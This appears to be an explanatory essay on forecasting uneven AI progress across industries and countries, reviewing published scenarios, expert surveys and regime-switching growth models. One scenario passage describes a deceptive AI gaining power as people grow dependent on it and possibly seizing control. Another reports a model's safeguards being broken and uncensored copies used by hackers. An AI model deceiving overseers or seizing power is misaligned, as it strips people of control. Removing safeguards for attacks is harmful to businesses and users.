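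### One score for the whole world

A single score cannot show how AI adoption differs between industries or countries. An adoption score of 3 could describe a world where every industry uses AI moderately, or one where half of them use it for everything and the other half hardly use it at all. The office's definitions add to the problem because they count uneven use as a form of low adoption. The lowest adoption score describes use that is "skewed towards certain tasks and sectors", so a country whose banks relied on AI while its hospitals avoided it would have no obvious score.

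The written descriptions show differences between industries and countries better than the scores do. In the Open Frontier scenario, technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff, while health and education see little effect on unemployment. The scenario scores 5 for distribution because many companies and countries compete to build the best models. But Chinese systems have become the default everywhere outside the United States and Europe, so many countries depend on one foreign power even though the world market is competitive.

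The capability score applies to the most capable general-purpose systems, so only one score can be correct at a time. But even these systems are better at some fields than others. At the lowest score, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. AI passed that level in mathematics with the proofs of November 2026, within five months of the scenarios' publication, but the description could still be accurate for other fields in 2030.

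The five scenarios also omit a future that earlier evidence makes plausible, in which AI is extremely capable but few organisations use it much. Adoption scores at least 4 in every scenario where capability scores 3 or more. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that laws, habits or restricted access could prevent this. A department that tested its plans against only these five scenarios would not be prepared for AI in laboratories to advance much faster than its use elsewhere.

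The scenarios are more successful at combining gradual and abrupt loss of control. In Transformation Economy, AI mostly does what its operators intend, but people overrule it less and less and slowly lose influence over decisions. In Take-Off, people approve recommendations they struggle to understand, and their gradually increasing dependence gives a deceptive system more power to pursue its own goals, which could allow it to seize power.

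The office encourages departments to write their own versions for particular policy areas, which would let them avoid the single scores. Officials could plan for hospitals under Slow Burn and for banks under Transformation Economy. They would then have to work out whether the two scenarios could coexist for long, since unemployed bank staff would pay less tax towards the hospitals and might apply for jobs there.

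### Two simpler ways to divide up the future

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, organised its 2025 scenarios in *The future of AI* around two main variables. The first is whether AI progresses quickly towards fully autonomous, general-purpose systems or gradually towards narrower tools. The second is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. CFG wrote five scenarios, each with two endings.

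In a scenario called Plateau, AI companies run short of good data, and in 2027 the leading one gambles on a final, enormous training run. In one ending, the run achieves little, investors pull out, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival's open-weight model matches the result four months later. A research collective then breaks that model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack businesses. The two endings reflect uncertainty about whether the run will work, but the second also includes both a plateau and a later jump in AI capability.

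The story includes some coexistence. Accountants rely on specialised AI agents while general-purpose agents still get lost in long tasks, and Europe gains ground while American investment stalls. But CFG still has to classify the whole scenario as gradual, because its two variables cannot describe a world where progress is fast in accounting and gradual in medicine.

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues allows for such a mixture because it separates the speed of AI's progress from the speed of its effects on society. The people they call economic sceptics may expect very capable AI soon but no economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what was happening in the laboratories.

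In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use, it was 2116. Taken literally, the researchers expected a delay of 69 years between capability and its full effect on work.

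That reading is probably too literal. Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of a question strongly affects the answers. The median date for full automation had also been 2164 a year earlier, so the estimate moved by 48 years in one year and does not reflect a firm belief. The survey does suggest that researchers imagine a much slower process when they think about jobs instead of tasks.

The RAND study does not compare countries. It reviews existing forecasts, so it clarifies what people disagree about but adds no evidence on who is right. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked it.

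### Between normal technology and singularity

O'Reilly and Loukides, in *What If? AI in 2026 and Beyond*, come closest to predicting outright that rival scenarios will coexist. They describe two scenarios for business readers. In the "economic singularity", AI does most intellectual work within the decade and transforms the economy. In the other, AI is a normal technology that takes decades to spread, as electricity did. They think the most likely outcome is in between, with AI transforming some industries rapidly while others resist for decades.

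Their example is AI that matches human ability in coding, text and video but remains a normal technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning. AI's progress in mathematics has since made the part about reasoning out of date, but the part about physical work still looks reasonable. They give no probabilities and don't list the industries in which AI would remain a normal technology.

They also list signs that would favour each scenario, such as job losses across many industries for the singularity and the continued need for human oversight for normal technology. They advise readers to watch for "which scenario is becoming correct". If industries diverge, both sets of signs will appear at the same time, and a reader looking for a single correct scenario will keep changing their mind. Tracking the signs separately for each industry would make more sense.

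The best-known versions of these two scenarios appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI automating AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, predicts gradual improvement of the kind that followed earlier inventions. Seven months later, the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

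The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think AI could have an economic impact comparable to the internet's and still fail at routine tasks in 2029. Both consider alignment unsolved and think AI should not control critical systems by itself. They support independent audits, more openness from developers, and governments able to follow what AI companies are doing. They also want to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored and to spread its benefits through the economy.

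They disagree about whether AI will accelerate its own progress. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make today's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their view is at its core an account of how AI affects society, and that their particular predictions matter less.

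Both groups could agree that by 2028 AI will have transformed software but not hospitals. Such a world would therefore not be a compromise between their views, which differ on what happens to hospitals once AI can improve itself. If AI began improving itself in 2032, both groups might turn out to be right about the years before then, and only one about the years after. Uneven progress today is therefore weak evidence for either side.

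### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put numbers on some of these possibilities. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours to complete.

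Respondents divided 100 percent among three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks. It can write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can work in any home or factory.

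An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people were at the time of the survey. The descriptions cover AI anywhere in the world, but the economic questions are about the United States.

| | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Median forecast of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
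| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% |
| All possibilities together | – | 2.5% | 10.1% |

The economists thus gave a 61 percent chance to AI that would astonish most people, but expected growth close to the country's current rate. The other groups' overall growth forecasts for the period were almost identical. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, while the AI specialists expected 5.3 percent.

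The last column is the clearest evidence that economists expect AI's capabilities to take off faster than its impact. Even if AI could outdo people at most tasks in 2030, they think it would assist with less than a quarter of working hours. The reason they gave most often for their growth forecasts was that AI would spread late and unevenly. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some expected the smallest gains in sectors where human labour is a bottleneck.

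These are the views of a small and self-selected group. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and the sample included just two of the famous economists the institute had hoped to recruit. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed them little. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical figures shown on the screen.

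### What the 5 percent figure means

Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which AI scenario will happen. They combined slow and moderate progress and compared them with rapid progress. The difference between these two cases accounted for only 5.1 percent of the *variance* (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) in growth up to 2030, and 5.3 percent in growth in the late 2040s.

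Knowing how AI turned out would hardly help an economist predict growth. In the economists' pooled forecasts, which include the range each considered possible, growth outcomes typically differ from the average by about 1.49 percentage points. Knowing only whether AI progress had been rapid by 2030 would reduce that difference to about 1.46 points.

Most of the remaining variance, 79 percent of the total, comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Another 16 percent comes from disagreement among economists about growth within the same scenario, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario is likely. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

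The low figure partly reflects the low probability of rapid progress, since an unlikely scenario adds little to the total spread. But on the survey's numbers, raising that probability to 50 percent would increase the share only to about 8 percent. Timing could also help explain the small share for 2025 to 2029, because AI that arrives in 2030 can't do much for growth in those years, but it doesn't explain why the share is just as small twenty years later.

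The figure is for growth in the whole American economy, which can stay steady while some industries grow quickly and others do not grow at all. It therefore does not mean that AI's effects will be similar everywhere.

### What nobody was asked

Respondents had to judge which description would best match the world overall in 2030, even if progress was uneven. This makes it impossible to tell from their answers whether they were unsure how fast AI would advance or expected slow and rapid progress to coexist. One economist might expect AI to advance evenly but have no idea whether slowly or rapidly, and give each a 50 percent chance. Another might be certain that AI will write prize-winning novels while robots struggle with dishwashers, but be unsure whether that counts as slow or rapid overall. This economist could also answer 50–50.

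Some respondents had a mixture in mind. Karger and colleagues report that when people's written explanations departed from the survey's descriptions, they most often assumed faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. The survey did not offer this mixture as an option, so it cannot show how likely they thought it was.

It did ask about jobs by type of work. Economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46 percent of the American labour force in 2025 to 52.5 percent in 2050, or 57.1 percent if AI progress was rapid. They expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13 percent to 11 percent, or 8 percent with rapid progress. By contrast, pay for builders and electricians soars in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, largely because the scenario leaves out capable robots.

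Respondents also predicted whether employment in particular occupations would grow by 2030. Most economists expected growth for health professionals and personal care workers and decline for clerks and machine operators. Their predictions were unrelated to a standard measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, and assuming rapid progress barely changed how the occupations ranked. An ageing population would also need more carers, so these predictions may have little to do with AI. Employment is also a poor measure of AI use, since a hospital could use AI heavily and still hire more nurses.

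The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts every month for three years about progress in particular fields. In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of its experts gave AI about an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. AI needed about one of the fifteen years the question allowed to solve one. If the panel's forecasts for medicine or robotics prove too optimistic over the same period, that would be good evidence that experts underestimate how uneven progress is.

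By February 2026, the panel's members thought rapid progress in AI capabilities was more likely than respondents to the institute's other survey had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

Asking experts about each field or country separately still doesn't show how likely they think different outcomes are to occur together. Suppose experts see a 60 percent chance that AI transforms programming by 2030 and a 40 percent chance that hospitals stay much as they are. The chance of both happening could be anything from zero to 40 percent, depending on whether the experts think that whatever transforms programming would also transform hospitals.

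## How to forecast several regimes at once

To judge whether a fast regime in programming will coexist with a slow one in hospitals, a forecaster needs to know how likely the two are to change together. Some statistical models include this likelihood, and economists have fitted several of them to past growth, but the models' predictions have been less accurate than their fit to past data.

### Formulas for uncertainty, coexistence and sequence

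Suppose that every industry is in either a fast or a slow regime, and that each regime makes some growth rates likelier than others. A forecaster who thinks that one regime holds everywhere, but does not know which, would calculate the chance of seeing a particular set of growth rates as

w × (chance if all industries are fast) + (1 − w) × (chance if all industries are slow)

where w is the forecaster's degree of belief in the fast regime.

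If regimes coexist, the two possibilities apply to each industry separately. The chance that one industry grows at a particular rate is

s × (chance if this industry is fast) + (1 − s) × (chance if this industry is slow)

where s is the share of industries in the fast regime. If the industries are independent, multiplying these chances together gives the chance of the whole set.

Both w and s could be 30 percent, but evidence affects them differently. As growth figures come in, w moves towards zero or 100 percent because the forecaster is learning which regime is true. The share s can stay at 30 percent even after the forecaster knows which regime each industry is in.

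In a sequence, industries move between regimes:

share fast next year = share fast now × chance of staying fast + share slow now × chance of turning fast

If 5 percent of slow industries turn fast each year and 10 percent of fast ones turn slow, an economy that starts entirely slow will be 27 percent fast after ten years and will eventually settle at one third. This model is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

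### Why averaging scenarios does not combine them

A common way to handle rival scenarios is *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each scenario's prediction by the scenario's probability given the data. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) points out that this method assumes exactly one scenario produced all the data. The weights reflect only uncertainty about which one it was, so with enough data nearly all the weight ends up on a single scenario.

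Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point is an "o" if it lies inside at least two of them and an "x" otherwise. Each circle is one hypothesis about where the o's are. A majority vote of the three circles classifies every point correctly. Model averaging puts more and more weight on whichever circle fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as data accumulate. The same would happen if the hypotheses had error rates of 20 and 19.99 percent.

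A forecaster of AI could make this mistake on a large scale. Suppose that three of ten industries grow by 20 percent and seven by 2 percent, but the forecaster considers only two scenarios, in which every industry grows by about 20 percent or every industry grows by about 2 percent. The forecaster initially gives the fast scenario a 30 percent probability and assumes that growth rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Because more industries are slow than fast, the forecaster would put the odds in favour of slow growth everywhere at about 400 billion to one, and would expect average growth of 2 percent when it is actually 7.4 percent.

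Minka's remedy is to add combinations of scenarios to the list of hypotheses. For example, "software is fast and hospitals are slow" has to be a separate scenario with its own probability. Averaging works properly if the list includes the true scenario.

### Ten industries with the same average growth

Take an economy of ten equally large industries. Each has a 30 percent chance of growing by 20 percent a year and otherwise grows by 2 percent. Expected growth for the whole economy is 7.4 percent, however the industries are related to one another. The range of possible results depends on the correlation between them:

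variance of average growth = variance of one industry's growth × (1/10 + 9/10 × correlation)

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 8.2 points for one industry.

| Correlation between industries | Standard deviation of the economy's growth | Chance that both regimes are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.6 points | 97% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 points | about half |
| 1 (all share one regime) | 8.2 points | 0% |

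If all ten industries share one regime, the economy grows by either 20 or 2 percent, and different regimes cannot coexist. If the industries' regimes are independent, different regimes will almost certainly coexist, and the chance that all ten industries boom together falls from 30 percent to about six in a million.

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of coexistence also depends on where the correlation comes from. If a coin toss decides whether the industries all share one regime or each get one independently, both regimes will be present 49 percent of the time. If the industries instead share an unknown chance of being fast, described by a standard beta distribution, both will be present about 55 percent of the time.

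Adding more industries doesn't make an economy's growth much more predictable if the industries' growth rates are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would still be 5.8 points in an economy of a thousand industries, compared with less than 0.3 if the industries were independent.

Two forecasters can therefore agree about each industry and about average growth, while one thinks coexistence impossible and the other thinks it nearly certain. They need to estimate coupling, which is how strongly changes in one industry affect the others. Correlation measures coupling only approximately, because industries can also change together for other reasons, such as a cheap new model reaching banks and insurers in the same month. The cause doesn't matter for predicting coexistence, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to shield one industry from changes in another.

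### Countries in different growth groups

A *finite mixture model* sorts units into groups while estimating a separate pattern for each group. In *Do All Countries Follow the Same Growth Process?*, Davis, Owen and Videras (2008) fitted one to economic growth in 74 countries over five-year periods between 1970 and 2000. Growth could depend differently in each group on a country's initial income, investment, education and population growth.

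Dividing the countries into two groups fitted the data best. Countries with stronger law and order were more likely to be in the faster-growing group. Latitude and access to the sea made no difference once the model included the quality of institutions. The groups did not follow the usual divisions by region or income. In a smaller sample of 47 countries, the faster-growing group had nine members, including Egypt, Sri Lanka and the United States.

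The slower group grew by an average of 1.17 percent a year. A country with that group's typical income, investment, schooling and population growth would have grown by 3.81 percent if it had followed the faster group's pattern. Most differences in growth remained unexplained, though. In the smaller sample, a basic model with two groups explained 21 percent of the variation, compared with 14 percent for a single group. Davis and colleagues also tried letting countries change groups, but this did not improve the fit.

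Paap and van Dijk (1998), in *Distribution and mobility of wealth of nations*, used a mixture model to divide 120 countries into rich and poor by output per person from 1960 to 1989. The difference between the two groups' averages more than doubled, although both averages grew at about the same rate. Few countries switched groups. Across the six five-year periods compared, 19 stayed rich and 86 stayed poor, and most of the moves were from rich to poor.

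Paap and van Dijk estimated from the yearly moves that each year a rich country had a 5 percent chance of joining the poor group and a poor country had a 1 percent chance of joining the rich one. If those rates continued, 83 percent of countries would end up poor. They called the framework much too simple for forecasting and treated the figure only as a sign of long-run tendencies. Their caution was warranted, because Ireland, Israel, Spain and Hong Kong, which the model put in the poor group after 1974, are all now high-income economies.

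The result also depended on the model's dividing line between rich and poor, which changed each period. A country could drop into the poor group while its income was rising if other countries' incomes rose faster. With a similar definition for AI, a hospital system that was adopting AI steadily could be relabeled "slow" merely because banks had sped up.

### Recognising a switch and predicting one

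Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled the American economy as switching between a regime of positive growth and one of negative growth. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model estimates it from output figures. Suppose an economist is 90 percent sure the economy is expanding, then sees a growth figure that is four times as likely in a recession. The odds of expansion fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or 69 percent. A second such figure would lower the probability to 36 percent, ignoring the chance that the regime changed in between.

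Hamilton (2016) reports in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, a later survey of these models, that the American economy grew by an average of 4.5 percent a year during expansions, which had a 95 percent chance of continuing from one quarter to the next. At that rate, an expansion would last five years on average and, at any point, have a 66 percent chance of lasting two more years. The model cannot predict in which quarter it will end.

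The model has matched the official dates of American recessions very well, but its estimate for each quarter uses the next quarter's data, so it recognises a recession a few months late and does not forecast it. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, found no clear consensus on how well switching models forecast. Late recognition would still be useful with AI, because governments could respond to a switch in one industry before it spread to others.

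How far a switch spreads depends on coupling, and American states offer some evidence. Hamilton and Michael Owyang found in *The Propagation of Regional Recessions* that states differed mostly in timing, with some entering or leaving a recession before others. Two states could therefore be in different regimes in a given quarter and still be closely coupled. Oil-producing and agricultural states, however, sometimes had recessions of their own. To distinguish a delay from real independence, a forecaster has to compare units over a period longer than the usual delay.

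*Medium Term Growth* (Jerzmanowski and Cuberes, 2011) describes a model in which countries switch between four growth regimes, which Jerzmanowski had estimated for many countries. If a regime lasted indefinitely, annual growth would average 2.1 percent in "stable growth", 0.1 percent in "stagnation", −1 percent in "crisis" and 6.3 percent in "miracle growth". Japan's average probabilities for 1970 to 1994 were 62 percent for stable growth, 33 percent for miracle growth and 5 percent for stagnation.

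A country's chance of switching growth regimes depended on its institutions. Countries with weak institutions spent about 60 percent of their time stagnating. They quite often started to grow fast but seldom kept it up, so a few years of rapid growth were poor evidence of a lasting change. If the same is true of AI adoption, a forecaster should treat the start of rapid growth and its continuation as separate events with different causes.

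Growth in one decade also poorly predicts growth in the next. In 150 countries, the correlation between growth in 1985–1995 and in 1995–2005 was only 0.3. Jerzmanowski and Cuberes also review an attempt by Ricardo Hausmann and colleagues to explain why countries' growth suddenly accelerates. Financial liberalisation and some other events raised the chance of an acceleration, but the events were poor predictors overall, since many reforms produced no acceleration and many accelerations followed no obvious change.

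### Hanson's overlapping growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, applied the idea of coexisting regimes to two million years of world output. In the simplest version, output is the sum of several parts, each doubling at its own constant rate. A faster-growing part can start tiny and grow for a long time before anyone notices it in the total.

For example, suppose that 1 percent of an economy doubles every year and the rest doubles every fifteen years. Total output grows by less than 6 percent in the first year. Seven years later, the fast part makes up 48 percent of the economy and total growth is about 51 percent a year. The slow part still grows at its old rate, so the two regimes coexist throughout, even as total growth rises sharply.

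A plain sum assumes that the old and new economies do not affect each other. Hanson therefore also tried a formula that allows them to interact:

combined output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x and y are the old and new parts. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. Above 1, the new part tends to replace the old one and the transition is sharp. Below 1, each helps the other and the transition is gradual.

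| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The plain sum needs an extra mode, which has no obvious meaning, to reproduce the slow start of the industrial revolution. With interaction, three modes are enough. The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for land and labour, and only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Because a describes how old and new activities combine, it is a rough measure of how two coexisting regimes affect each other. The correlation between industries is a separate quantity that reflects how likely they are to be in the same regime.

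Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data from before 1900. The plain sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version with interaction, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because its estimate for the full arrival of industry was about 2060 instead of 2020.

Hanson assumed that the next change would resemble earlier ones and used the preferred version to estimate that the economy might one day double every one to two and a half weeks. The abstract of a later version of his paper weakly suggests that such a growth mode might appear within a century. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the change itself to take less than five years. His estimates of its date ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier mode he used and how he measured its length. Those before 2000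 were already wrong when he published them.

These forecasts rely on very few transitions and on the choice of formula. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that work on long-run growth, including Hanson's, rarely addresses systematically how to measure a model's fit. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises in constant steps rather than exponentially, and that the steps grew larger only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than exponential growth. World output also depends on population and equipment, so this evidence does not directly refute Hanson's model, but it shows that a regime can look stable under one formula and keep changing under another.

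### Linking scenarios for the world, countries and industries

When there is too little data to fit a model, forecasters can use *cross-impact balances* to check which combinations of regimes make sense. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced the method in 2006. Experts list the factors that matter and the states each factor could be in. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of the others.

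Suppose that experts consider a scenario in which laboratories progress rapidly, medical rules are strict and hospitals use little AI. They score the influence of rapid progress as +1 on heavy hospital use and −1 on light use, and the influence of strict rules as −2 on heavy use and +2 on light use. Light use is consistent with the scenario because its total is +1, while heavy use totals −1. The rules have to pass the same test. If rapid progress has a score of −1 for strict rules and light hospital use has a score of +2, strict rules total +1. Relaxed rules have the opposite scores and total −1, so strict rules are consistent too, and rapid laboratory progress can coexist with light hospital use.

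If the experts instead gave rapid progress a score of +3 for promoting heavy hospital use, heavy use would total +1 and light use −1, so the scenario would fail. The only disagreement would then be over whether pressure from better AI is stronger than medical rules.

One table covering every country and industry would soon become too large to check. In 2016, Vanessa Schweizer and Jude Kurniawan addressed this problem in climate research by splitting a large table into smaller linked ones. For AI, one table might cover global factors such as chip supply and relations between governments, while others might cover each country's industries. Each national scenario would have to be consistent with the global one. If a national result affected the world, as a ban on chip exports would, forecasters would have to check the global table again.

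The method can expose contradictions that forecasters would miss if they wrote a separate scenario for each industry. But it does not produce probabilities, and a consistent scenario may still be very unlikely. Its results are also only as reliable as the experts' scores.

### A procedure for AI

To combine these methods, a forecaster can first list units, such as programming, banking, hospitals and construction in each of three countries. A unit should be small enough for one regime to describe it fairly well, but large enough for a statistical agency to publish regular figures on it. "Hospitals" is too broad if radiology and nursing seem likely to follow different regimes.

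Each unit then needs a measurable definition of its regimes. Hausmann and colleagues counted a country as accelerating if its output per person grew by more than 3.5 percent a year, growth had risen by more than 2 percentage points, and output seven years later was above its previous peak. A definition for AI could have the same structure. For instance, an industry might be in a fast regime if its output per hour grew by at least 8 percent a year for three years, and at least 4 percentage points faster than in the previous decade. The forecaster should name the agency whose figures will settle the forecast and say whether later revisions count.

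Growth rates measure only impact takeoff. Forecasters could measure polarity by, for example, how many months a ministry would need to replace its AI supplier, and human control by the share of deliberately planted mistakes its staff catch. They could then classify an industry as being in a fast growth regime and under firm human control at the same time.

A forecaster can estimate coupling from how widely earlier accelerations in productivity spread. In the 1920s, productivity sped up in 13 of 14 American manufacturing groups, which suggests strong coupling within manufacturing. The gains of the 1970s and 1980s, however, appeared in scattered industries. These cases are too few and too different to settle how strong coupling will be for AI, so forecasters also need experts' judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey can't provide this estimate, because respondents were asked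 which scenario would best match the world as a whole.

Conditional questions would help. Suppose that experts give banking and law each a 30 percent chance of being fast by 2032. They should also say how likely law is to be fast *if* banking is. When both industries have the same overall chance,

correlation = (conditional chance − overall chance) / (1 − overall chance)

An answer of 30 percent implies a correlation of zero, 37 percent implies 0.1, and 65 percent implies 0.5. Most people would find this question easier to answer than one about correlations. Asking about several dates would show whether the experts expect law to follow banking after a delay.

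Coupling may also change, since bottlenecks could keep it weak for years until AI can remove them. A forecaster who sees an 80 percent chance that the ten industries in the example are independent, and a 20 percent chance that they all move together, should put the chance of coexistence at 78 percent.

The forecaster should treat global events separately, because human extinction or a worldwide takeover would override the regimes in every industry and country, however weakly coupled they were. If such events had a combined risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding them for ten years would be 90 percent, and the chance of coexistence for independent industries would fall from 97 to 88 percent. The forecaster should also list what each event would override, since a singleton, for example, would not necessarily make industries grow at the same rate. The risk may also depend on local regimes.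 If a fast regime in AI research makes a takeover more likely, the model has to include that link.

Finally, the forecaster has to score the whole pattern as well as each industry. Suppose that three of the ten industries turn out to be fast. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, is 0.21 for anyone who gave each industry 30 percent, whatever they thought about coupling. Their probabilities for the pattern as a whole are very different:

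| Outcome | All share one regime | Coin toss, correlation 0.5 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of ten are fast | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| All ten are fast | 30% | 15% | 0.0006% |
| All ten are slow | 70% | 36% | 3% |

A logarithmic score for these probabilities rewards the forecaster who got the coupling right. It also penalizes anyone who gave zero probability to what happened, which is a good reason to give unexpected outcomes some probability.

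### Few transitions and flexible definitions

Even a carefully scored forecast provides little evidence if the world goes through only one transition. Ten industries whose growth rates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information on average growth as two independent ones. Hanson's three modes of output have only two transitions between them, and Philippon's productivity series has three changes of pace. No statistical method can reliably estimate a rate from so few cases, so estimates for AI should have wide ranges.

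The choice of threshold can also affect what a researcher finds. Hausmann and colleagues counted 83 growth accelerations. In a study that Jerzmanowski and Cuberes review, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used a stricter statistical test and found only 43. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the data could make accelerations look common or rare. Researchers can also vary the number of regimes. Jerzmanowski started with two and added more as long as they all looked distinct.

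A mixture with enough regimes can fit almost any past data. In the basic model that Davis and colleagues fitted to 47 countries, each added group improved the fit, up to five. They chose two groups because their measures subtract a penalty for each added parameter, and a third group improved the fit by less than the penalty. Such penalties discourage overfitting to existing data, but they don't apply to a verbal prediction that "some industries will change quickly and others slowly". In the ten-industry example with independent industries, that prediction has a 97 percent chance of coming true but would not help anyone decide which industry to prepare.

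Such a forecast can fail if the forecaster commits to units, thresholds, dates and probabilities in advance. A forecaster might publish a 90 percent chance that programming will pass the growth threshold by 2032, a 10 percent chance that hospitals will, and an 11 percent chance that hospitals will if programming does. If both pass, the forecaster cannot defend the prediction by redefining "fast" or by pointing to a slow part of the hospital system. If a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, the forecaster can publish a better one for the next round, but should still score the original forecast by the original definition.
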